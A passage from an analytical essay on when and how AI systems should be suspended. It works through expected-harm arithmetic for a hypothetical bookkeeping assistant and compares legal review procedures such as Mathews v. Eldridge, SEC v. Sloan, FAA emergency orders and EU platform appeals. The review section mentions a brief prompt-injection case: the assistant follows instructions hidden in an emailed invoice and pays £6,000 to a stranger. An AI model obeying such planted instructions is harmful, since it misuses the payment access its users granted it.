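The loss of 3 is probably too pessimistic, because customers who move to another assistant also get their work done, so b would fall along with r. Similarly, during Italy's ChatGPT ban, people who used virtual private networks kept the service but went without the protection. The balance gets worse when the people doing harm are more determined than others to get round a stop, as thieves usually are.

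A low r weakens some popular arguments for suspension. Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, wanted US government agencies to stop using Grok until someone had reviewed its safety. He argues that a pause can be reversed and doesn't assume wrongdoing, which is a good argument for suspensions in general. But members of the public were making the abusive images on X, so taking Grok away from civil servants would have prevented very few of them. Branch's better argument is that a company with such poor control over one feature may have poor control over others. An agency that accepted it would have to separately estimate the harm Grok could do in government work.

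The rule also shows how sure the company has to be. Withdrawing the assistant is worthwhile when p is above 10%, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. Switching off payments is worthwhile above 2.5%. In the earlier example, a report that passed one check had a 15.5% chance of being right, which was enough to justify either measure. A flood of false reports cut that chance to 1.8%, which was too low for both. A second check raised it enough to justify either measure again.

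### Harm that nobody can undo

Posner counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm the loser can't make good with money after the trial. Decisions about suspension need a similar adjustment. If banks can recover 80% of the stolen payments, h falls from 100 to 20. Withdrawing the assistant then averts an expected harm of 2 a day, less than the 5 it costs. Switching off payments is still slightly worthwhile, because it averts 1.6 a day at a cost of 1.

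Whether money can repair a harm also depends on who has to pay. In Posner's case, the distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the stapler maker was insolvent and could not have paid damages. The stapler maker's losses were less of a worry because the distributor was rich and had put up a $5 million bond. A victim of a small AI company may likewise be unable to collect damages, and a small company that loses its customers to a mistaken suspension may not survive long enough to be compensated. But if thousands of people have copied an image of a child, money cannot repair the harm, whoever pays.

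Catastrophes need another adjustment because their harm doesn't build up day by day. Suppose a model may help people make a dangerous pathogen, and an outbreak would do harm worth a million. If the report is right, the chance of an outbreak on any given day is 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm, h, is 1,000 a day. With r at 0.5 and b at 5, stopping is worthwhile if there is at least a 1% chance that the report is right.

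Waiting to see what happens is also much worse here than in the bookkeeper's case. Thefts leave evidence every day, so a company that wrongly keeps the payment feature running will soon notice and can correct its mistake. With a model that might contribute to an outbreak, no such evidence appears until the outbreak happens.

This reasoning is easy to exploit because anyone can claim a catastrophe. If decision-makers multiply the claimed harm by any fixed small probability, a liar can get a model stopped by writing "millions will die." Decision-makers therefore need evidence for the size of the harm as well as its probability. A report showing that the model completed a difficult step towards a weapon, which ordinary software can't do, justifies stopping it even if the probability of harm is low. An unsupported claim that it could do so justifies a quick test, and the probability should stay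 close to zero until someone runs one.

Suspending a model can also be catastrophic when essential services depend on it. The cost of stopping, b, is then very large too, and restricting the model to essential customers may be the only measure that passes the test.

### What a restart costs and what a short stop can buy

Service doesn't return to normal as soon as a system comes back. Staff have to reconnect accounts, look for duplicate payments and persuade customers to trust the product again. Luka let people who had joined Replika before February 2023 go back to the old version seven weeks after it changed, but restoring a companion seems to reduce users' sense of loss without removing it. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and distant, and to rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average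 was 51, or 39 if the company let them restore the original. People who imagined no change gave ratings of 8 and 16. The scenario was imaginary, so the gap between ratings matters more than the exact numbers.

Restart costs make a brief stop harder to justify, because it protects people for only a few days. It can still be worthwhile if it protects them while someone checks whether the report of harm is correct.

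Suppose the company behind the bookkeeper's assistant can settle that in two days, and that otherwise nobody will know for 30 days. Restarting the assistant after a full withdrawal costs 20, while switching payments off and on again costs nothing extra. The other numbers stay the same, with p at 0.2. The table gives the expected gain over 30 days compared with doing nothing.

| Plan | Expected gain |
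|---|---|
| Withdraw the assistant for 30 days without checking | 130 |
| Withdraw it at once, check for two days, restore it if the report is wrong | 242 |
| Leave it running during the check, withdraw it if the report is right | 248 |
| Switch off payments during the check, withdraw it if the report is right | 262 |

Most of the gain comes from the check. Suspending the assistant for a month without a check protects customers, but there is an 80% chance that it deprives them of a harmless product. With the check, the company learns whether to keep the assistant suspended for the other 28 days. If the report is right, each of those days of suspension produces a net gain of 45, because it prevents 50 of harm for a loss of 5.

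Withdrawing the assistant during the two-day check is slightly worse than leaving it running. The protection is worth 10, but there is an 80% chance that the company will pay the restart cost of 20 for nothing, an expected loss of 16. Restart costs therefore raise the break-even p for a two-day stop from 10% to 25%. Switching off payments avoids this problem because the company can turn them back on with a setting.

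These calculations assume that the check takes the same time whether or not the system is running, but stopping the system can speed it up or slow it down. If the thefts stop when the company switches off payments, that is evidence that the payment feature was responsible, and engineers can't get that evidence while the feature is on. But a stopped agent produces no new logs. The case for a short stop is much weaker if stopping wouldn't speed up the check and the company has no cheap measure available.

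### When the numbers are guesses

Judge Swygert, who dissented in Posner's case, thought that nobody could assign values to the formula's terms. "We are never told how to measure P or Hp or Hd," he wrote. He also feared that lawyers would use numbers to make their arguments look stronger and that judges would treat the result as more certain than it was.

The criticism was right about the case itself, since Posner never put figures into his own formula. He knew only that the distributor had between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, and he called its likely loss substantial but hesitated to call it great. Posner replied that he meant the formula as a short way to set out what judges already had to consider and how those factors fit together, not as a calculator.

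A practical way to test how much the guesses matter in a suspension decision is to try the worst ones. Suppose the company behind the assistant knows only that p is between 5% and 40% and h is between 50 and 200. Withdrawing the assistant averts between 1.25 and 40 a day and costs 5, so the rule gives no clear answer. Switching off payments averts between 1 and 32 and costs 1, so it breaks even at the lowest guesses. The company needs better numbers to justify withdrawing the assistant but not to justify switching off payments, which is a good reason to switch off payments first and work on the numbers for withdrawal afterwards.

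Comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of waiting is less reliable for catastrophes. The decision to stop a model can depend on whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and nobody has the records to tell which is right, so the answer is largely a guess. A government that stops a model based on such a guess should at least publish the number so that others can dispute it.

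Interested parties will also guess in their own favor. A developer will tend to exaggerate b and play down h, and a rival will do the reverse. Separating the factors makes this bias easier to catch. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, the two sides disagreed mainly about h and r. A rule requiring officials to write down an estimate of r might have prompted them to try Amazon's requests on other companies' models before issuing the order.

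A harder problem is that the rule adds up gains and losses to different people. Grok's paying subscribers enjoyed editing pictures of women and children who had never agreed to it. If enough subscribers enjoyed it enough, the rule could in principle favor leaving the tool on. Courts avoid this result partly by refusing to count benefits that someone had no right to, and decisions about suspension should do the same. The pleasure of undressing a stranger in a picture shouldn't count towards b, which should include only the harmless uses that a stop would interrupt. X could have kept nearly all of those uses by blocking edits to photographs of people.

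## Reviewing a suspension after it has taken effect

The estimates behind a suspension go out of date quickly as engineers read the logs and testers check whether other systems have the reported fault. The suspension may stop making sense within days, so someone has to decide whether to lift, narrow or confirm it.

Suppose the company behind the bookkeeper's office assistant switched off payments for every customer after the assistant sent £6,000 to a stranger. Reviewers first have to check whether the report was right, and the logs confirm that the assistant followed instructions hidden in an emailed invoice. They then have to decide whether the suspension was too broad. The trick works only on the one customer in ten who lets the assistant pay new suppliers without approval, so the rest have been paying bills by hand unnecessarily. The company must also decide what to change before it restores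 payments, and it makes approval compulsory for new suppliers. Finally, someone has to decide who bears the loss. The bookkeeper has lost £6,000 and other customers have lost hours of work, and their contracts may not entitle them to any compensation.

A review can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. The Commerce Department's review of Fable 5 was mostly about what Anthropic had to change, and nobody compensated customers for the nineteen days.

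### When the US government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take someone's property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard first. The modern test comes from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 George Eldridge told the authorities that his condition had not improved, but they decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped his payments. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that a full hearing afterwards was enough.

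The Court weighed three factors, which LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge* summarises:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the money and effort the safeguard would take

The Court reasoned in part that Eldridge would receive back pay if he won. Justice Brennan dissented, according to Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge*. He pointed out that the family had lost its home in the meantime. An AI company in the same position would be worse off in one respect, because it would not be compensated for the customers it had lost.

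For an order like the one against Fable 5, the three factors favor a short hearing over none. The private interest was large, and an extra safeguard, such as spending half a day trying Amazon's requests on other companies' models, could have considerably reduced the risk of a mistake. Officials would have had to weigh these against what hackers might do with another half day of access.

When delay itself is dangerous, officials can act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors seize a cold store's poultry, which they considered rotten, because the owner could sue them afterwards if the meat was sound. But a lawful emergency suspension can become unlawful if the later hearing is too slow. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that New York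 could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards, and he could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his case.

These rights mostly belong to the company, not its users. In 1980 the Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government stopped paying for care there, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that lost access to a suspended model would probably have no right to a hearing either. The Constitution also restrains only governments, so if a developer suspends a customer's agent, the customer has to rely on the contract and ordinary consumer law.

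### Three procedures with deadlines

US courts, the stock-market regulator and the aviation regulator can all halt activities before anyone has ruled on the facts, each on its own timetable.

| | Temporary restraining order | Trading suspension | Emergency aviation order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | A federal judge | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
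| First chance to object | A request to cancel it, on two days' notice or less | A sworn petition to the SEC itself | A petition within 2 days, which a judge decides within 5 |
| Full hearing | As early as possible, before any longer injunction | None for the suspension itself | Within 30 days of the appeal |
| When it ends | After 14 days at most, with an extension of up to 14 more for good cause, or longer by consent | After 10 trading days | When the case does, within 60 days |
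| Protection against loss | A deposit from whoever asked for it | None | Legal fees, if the FAA had no substantial justification |

A judge who issues a restraining order without hearing the other side must write down why the harm would be irreparable and why there was no time for notice. The target therefore knows from the first day which claims it has to answer.

### Why the SEC could not keep renewing a ten-day order

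The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days without warning. In April 1975 it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of the share price. The SEC renewed the suspension each time it expired, issuing 37 orders in all, until May 2, 1976. It had already suspended trading in the same shares for 14 months over allegedly misleading press releases. Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares and had traded in many more, sued and argued the case himself.

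In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Sloan. The majority called suspension without notice "an awesome power with a potentially devastating impact" and held that one set of facts could justify only one ten-day order, though a new scheme could justify another. The SEC had argued that getting a court injunction takes time and evidence. The Court answered that Congress had thought ten days long enough to gather the evidence, and that the SEC had asked a court for an injunction on the day it began its first series of orders.

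Justice Brennan thought the majority had been too gentle with the SEC, which had once kept trading in one company's shares suspended for 13 years. The SEC's notices repeated the same standard sentence about the public interest, and when it offered Sloan a hearing, it required him to explain under oath why its unpublished conclusions were wrong. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot" and warned that a time limit would do little unless the SEC also had to state its reasons.

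The case also showed that short suspensions are hard for courts to supervise. Even two orders in a row would end after 20 days, long before a court could rule, and the SEC argued that the dispute had ended with the suspension. The justices heard the case anyway because the SEC could easily do the same thing to the same people again. Legion LegalTech might have made a similar argument about a repeat suspension after Fable 5 came back, but it dropped its lawsuit.

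A suspension's expiry doesn't guarantee a return to normal. In a recent series of SEC suspensions, mostly of foreign companies whose shares promoters had hyped on social media, stock exchanges nearly always added longer halts of their own with no end date, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts*. For shares that trade outside the exchanges, an SEC bulletin says brokers generally have to file paperwork about the company before they can invite investors to trade again. Similarly, a cloud company might keep an AI model offline as a precaution after the government's order expires.

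### How pilots get a grounding reviewed

The FAA can take away a pilot's or an airline's licence immediately if it finds that safety requires it. Appeals go to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* describes two challenges that run at the same time. The pilot can first dispute that there is an emergency, and if a judge agrees, the pilot can fly until the case ends. The pilot can also appeal against the order within ten days, and the judge announces a decision at the end of the hearing. A pilot who needs longer to prepare can waive the deadlines.

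Congress added the first stage in 2000, after the FAA had grounded Bob Hoover, a famous aerobatics pilot, because inspectors thought he looked frail. Several doctors had found him fit. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* counted 24 petitions in the stage's first six months, and none succeeded. Six failed because of procedural errors, such as missing the two-day deadline or forgetting to attach the order.

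The other 18 petitions failed mainly because the judge had to assume that everything the FAA alleged was true and could decide only whether it would amount to an emergency. In one case, the FAA questioned an airline dispatcher's training records in March 2000. The dispatcher sent in certified details, heard nothing for five months, and then received an emergency order. The judge found this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. When AVweb's author asked him what sort of petition could succeed, he said it would be hard to think of any.

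NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) describes how pilots' unions and trade groups later pressed for a change. The Transport Workers Union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win, as a plaintiff must to get a preliminary injunction. The FAA replied that nobody could establish the facts in five days, and that the full hearing was for that. The NTSB kept the assumption, as NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, reported with regret. But its rules, which the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations) reproduces, now make clear that judges must consider evidence about the emergency itself. The NTSB gave the example of a pilot whom the FAA accused of leaving a drug test early. He showed that he had passed a drug test and a breath test at the same place within about three hours, and he won.

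This system would have suited Anthropic badly. The company could have obtained a ruling on the emergency by 19 June, a week after the order, and a hearing by mid-July. But the judge would have had to assume that the jailbreak was as serious as officials alleged, which was the main point in dispute. A strict ten-day limit would have helped Anthropic more. Unless the government had found new facts, the order would have lapsed on 22 June, eight days before the government accepted Anthropic's repair. Under the rules for restraining orders, the first 14 days would have ended on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations, and an extension could have kept Fable 5 suspended until after its repair.

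### How often reviewers reverse a stop

Aviation has the longest record. *Aviation Safety* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, covers 3,742 cases that the FAA began with emergency orders and closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. In more than three-quarters of them, the holder lost the licence at least temporarily. In fewer than 5%, the FAA dropped the case because it found no violation or too little evidence. GAO's earlier *Emergency Revocations* found that five of 52 orders against air taxi and commuter operators were later overturned or reduced.

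Reversals by judges seem to be rare. AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2007) reports that the FAA revoked the licences of Michael Tarascio, a charter company owner, in an emergency order four years after one of the company's jets crashed. An NTSB judge restored them less than five weeks later for lack of proof. Tarascio's lawyer said that only 1% of such orders are reversed, though he had just won and so had some reason to emphasise how unusual that is.

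These low figures are poor evidence that quick decisions are usually right, because the FAA rarely decided quickly. In half the cases it took more than about four months to issue the "emergency" order after learning of the violation, and in some it took over two years, while the pilot could keep flying. In December 2024 AOPA, the main association of private pilots, was still complaining that the FAA uses the emergency label too freely. An AI suspension decided within a day would very probably be wrong more often than an order that followed four months of investigation.

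Figures from Europe are much higher. Since 2024, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act has let people in the EU take disputes with online platforms to certified independent bodies. The platform pays nearly all the cost but doesn't have to follow the rulings. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of these bodies, including User Rights in Berlin.

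| What the reviewer examined | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency orders | 3,742 | Under 5% dropped |
| FAA orders against air taxi and commuter operators | 52 | 10% overturned or reduced |
| Posts that platforms had removed (Appeals Centre) | Nearly 600 | 52% overturned |
| Accounts that platforms had suspended (Appeals Centre) | Under 150 | 35% overturned |
| Cases with a full legal review (User Rights) | Not given | 72% found unjustified |

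The aviation figures cover every order, but the European figures cover only disputed decisions. If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 20 owners complain and 7 of them win, the overturn rate is 35%, but reviewers have found mistakes in only 0.7% of the suspensions. The 980 owners who did not complain may have deserved suspension or may have given up. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable.

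The European bodies have struggled mainly to get evidence. The Appeals Centre made over 10,200 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform had not sent the disputed material, so the Centre found for the user by default. Of more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, it could examine fewer than 150. A default ruling does little for the user if the platform can ignore it. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok followed User Rights' recommendations in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. A reviewer of AI suspensions would depend just as much on logs and test results that the developer or the government holds. It would need the power to demand them, and a rule that ends the suspension if whoever imposed it doesn't hand them over.

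Companies sometimes reverse a decision when asked to reconsider it. At User Rights, 36% of completed cases ended because the platform reversed its decision after seeing the complaint, before any ruling. The share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.

### Why so few people contest a stop

Cost and fear partly explain why so few people contest copyright takedowns. Time also matters, since a review that takes longer than the suspension can't restore anything. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, more than three times as long as Fable 5 was offline.

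Large companies have a further reason not to challenge an order. Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's approval to get its models back after the June order, and will need the department's goodwill for future ones. It therefore negotiated, while a small customer went to court. A lack of appeals against a regulator is thus weak evidence that its orders are right.

Cheaper review can reduce wrongful removals. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played either online services deciding whether to remove content or the creators of that content. Services that make such decisions tend to remove too much, as copyright hosts do. Fiala and Husovec added an outside body to settle disputes, with fees that made wrongful removals cost the service money. The services then removed less lawful content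 and decided more accurately, largely because creators complained.

This is a laboratory game with small sums at stake, so the size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI, but the mechanism plausibly would. A bookkeeper won't pay a lawyer to restore her AI assistant's ability to make payments, but she might fill in a free form if the company had to pay a fee whenever it lost.

### What reformers have proposed since June 2026

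On the night of the order, Anthropic called for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Maldonado's proposal, the fullest one made public, goes beyond notice, deadlines and an appeal. She would borrow the procedure security researchers use for software flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence, and the company would have a fixed period to repair its safeguards and prove that the repair worked. Regulators would go further only if that failed, and then in steps, such as requiring extra safeguards on the dangerous behavior or limiting access to vetted users. She thinks the administration could adopt most of this without waiting for Congress.

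She would also require the government to show, before it restricts an American model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same ability. This comparison is useful evidence and might have settled the Fable 5 dispute in a day, but making it an absolute condition goes too far. X should have switched off Grok's photo editing when users were making thousands of abusive images with it, even though other "undressing" tools were available. Under such a rule, if several companies offered the same dangerous ability, each could point to the others and none would have to stop.

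Officials can reply that secrecy and speed sometimes rule out such procedures. Written reasons may reveal how an intelligence agency learned of a threat, or teach other people the jailbreak. A repair period makes sense while only one trusted company knows the technique, but much less sense once someone has posted it online and attackers are using it. The FAA and the SEC have both argued, in their own fields, that gathering evidence takes more time than an emergency allows.

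American courts have already found a compromise that weakens the argument from secrecy. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. Officials could have told Anthropic on 12 June which requests worried them without naming their sources. This would have been easier because Amazon had already told the company.

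The need for speed justifies skipping a hearing more than it justifies skipping written reasons, which take an hour or two to write. Anthropic did get a chance to respond that Friday, in three telephone calls. But it had no written claim to respond to, and it spoke only to people who had already taken a position.

### Choices in designing a review

**Expiry.** An order "until further notice" leaves the company to persuade officials to lift it. If the order ends on a fixed date, officials have to justify more time, and a forgotten suspension can't become a ban. But a harmful system could return because a test took 12 days instead of 10, and regulators with small staffs, such as the EU's AI Office, would object to fixed dates for that reason. *Sloan*'s rule against renewing a suspension over the same facts is too strict for AI. The justices thought the SEC could publish what it knew and let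 investors judge for themselves, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent is attacking can't protect himself by reading a notice. The rule would also prevent renewal on the eleventh day if the only reason for it was that the original fault was still unrepaired. A better rule would let a judge or another outsider extend the suspension if the authority shows what it has learned and what it still has to find out.

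The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. Making the government prove its case from the first hour would protect companies from suspensions based on rumors but leave some dangerous systems running. Making the company prove its system safe would do the opposite, and few companies could do it, since nobody can show that a model has no jailbreaks. The burden could change with time. One law firm that commented on the aviation rules proposed that the FAA should swear that a danger was imminent, and that judges should then presume its facts true unless the pilot rebutted them. That approach would suit the first few days of an AI suspension. After a week or two, the authority has had time to reproduce the harm and should have to prove it. Security agencies would object to swearing to secret intelligence, and developers would object to any presumption.

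**An independent technical reviewer** could tell officials that they had made a mistake without embarrassing a boss. The NTSB's judges don't work for the FAA, but the testers who judged Anthropic's repair worked for the government that had imposed the order, some of them in the department that issued it. An independent reviewer would need its own experts, security clearances and access to models that companies guard closely, and most qualified people have ties to a developer. Developers would worry about leaks, and the department would resent a second opinion. Independence also achieves little if the reviewer must accept the department's facts, as the first 24 pilots found.

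**Published reasons** let other developers avoid the same fault and let outsiders see whether officials treat rivals alike. The public account of why Fable 5 could return began with a post on X, in which Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). Other companies could not tell from this what they had to do. But publication can also spread a jailbreak or damage a company over a claim that proves false. An authority could publish the legal basis, the kind of harm and the conditions for return on the first day, and hold back the technical details until the developer has repaired the fault. Agencies might still resist putting reasons in writing. In 2012 the NTSB proposed that pilots could have a case dismissed if the FAA sent an emergency order without the releasable part of its investigation report, but the current rules contain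 no such provision.

**Partial return** ends some of the loss while some questions remain open, as when Mythos 5 went back to more than a hundred organisations five days before Fable 5 returned. If nothing goes wrong, it also produces evidence that a wider return is safe. The drawback is that officials decide who regains access first. Big American institutions got their tools back first, and some foreign partners were still waiting in July. Small firms and customers abroad would reasonably object unless the authority published its criteria and let anyone apply.

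**Compensation** is the hardest to design. Paying companies for mistaken suspensions would make officials weigh the financial cost to the company, which they otherwise don't bear, and would keep a small developer in business until the review cleared it. Aviation law offers only legal fees. Air Trek, a charter airline, won some after the NTSB found the FAA's case against it unsupported. In *Turner and Coonan v. NTSB* (2010), two people got nothing because the FAA had withdrawn its case before the hearing, so no judge had ruled in their favor. An agency can therefore avoid paying by withdrawing its case early. A similar rule would have given Anthropic nothing, since the Commerce Department lifted its order without a ruling.

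The more generous alternative is to pay whenever the report turns out to be wrong. However, a good decision to suspend can rest on a report that is probably wrong. In the earlier example, a report with a 15.5% chance of being right was enough to justify withdrawing the bookkeeper's assistant, so the government would owe money after about 85% of such stops, even though every one was justified. Treasuries would object, and potential victims should too, because officials who had to pay for stopping a harmless system but never for leaving a harmful one running would learn to wait. This is the opposite of the copyright host's bias.

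Under a narrower rule, the authority would pay compensation only if it had no reasonable basis for the order or kept it in place after the evidence stopped supporting it. Officials could still act quickly on a frightening report, but the longer they went without checking it, the more they would risk having to pay. If a private complainant requested the suspension, a deposit like the one courts require could cover the loss, with an exemption for people who can't afford it. Customers, who would usually have lost the most, would still receive nothing under any of these rules unless their contracts provided for it.
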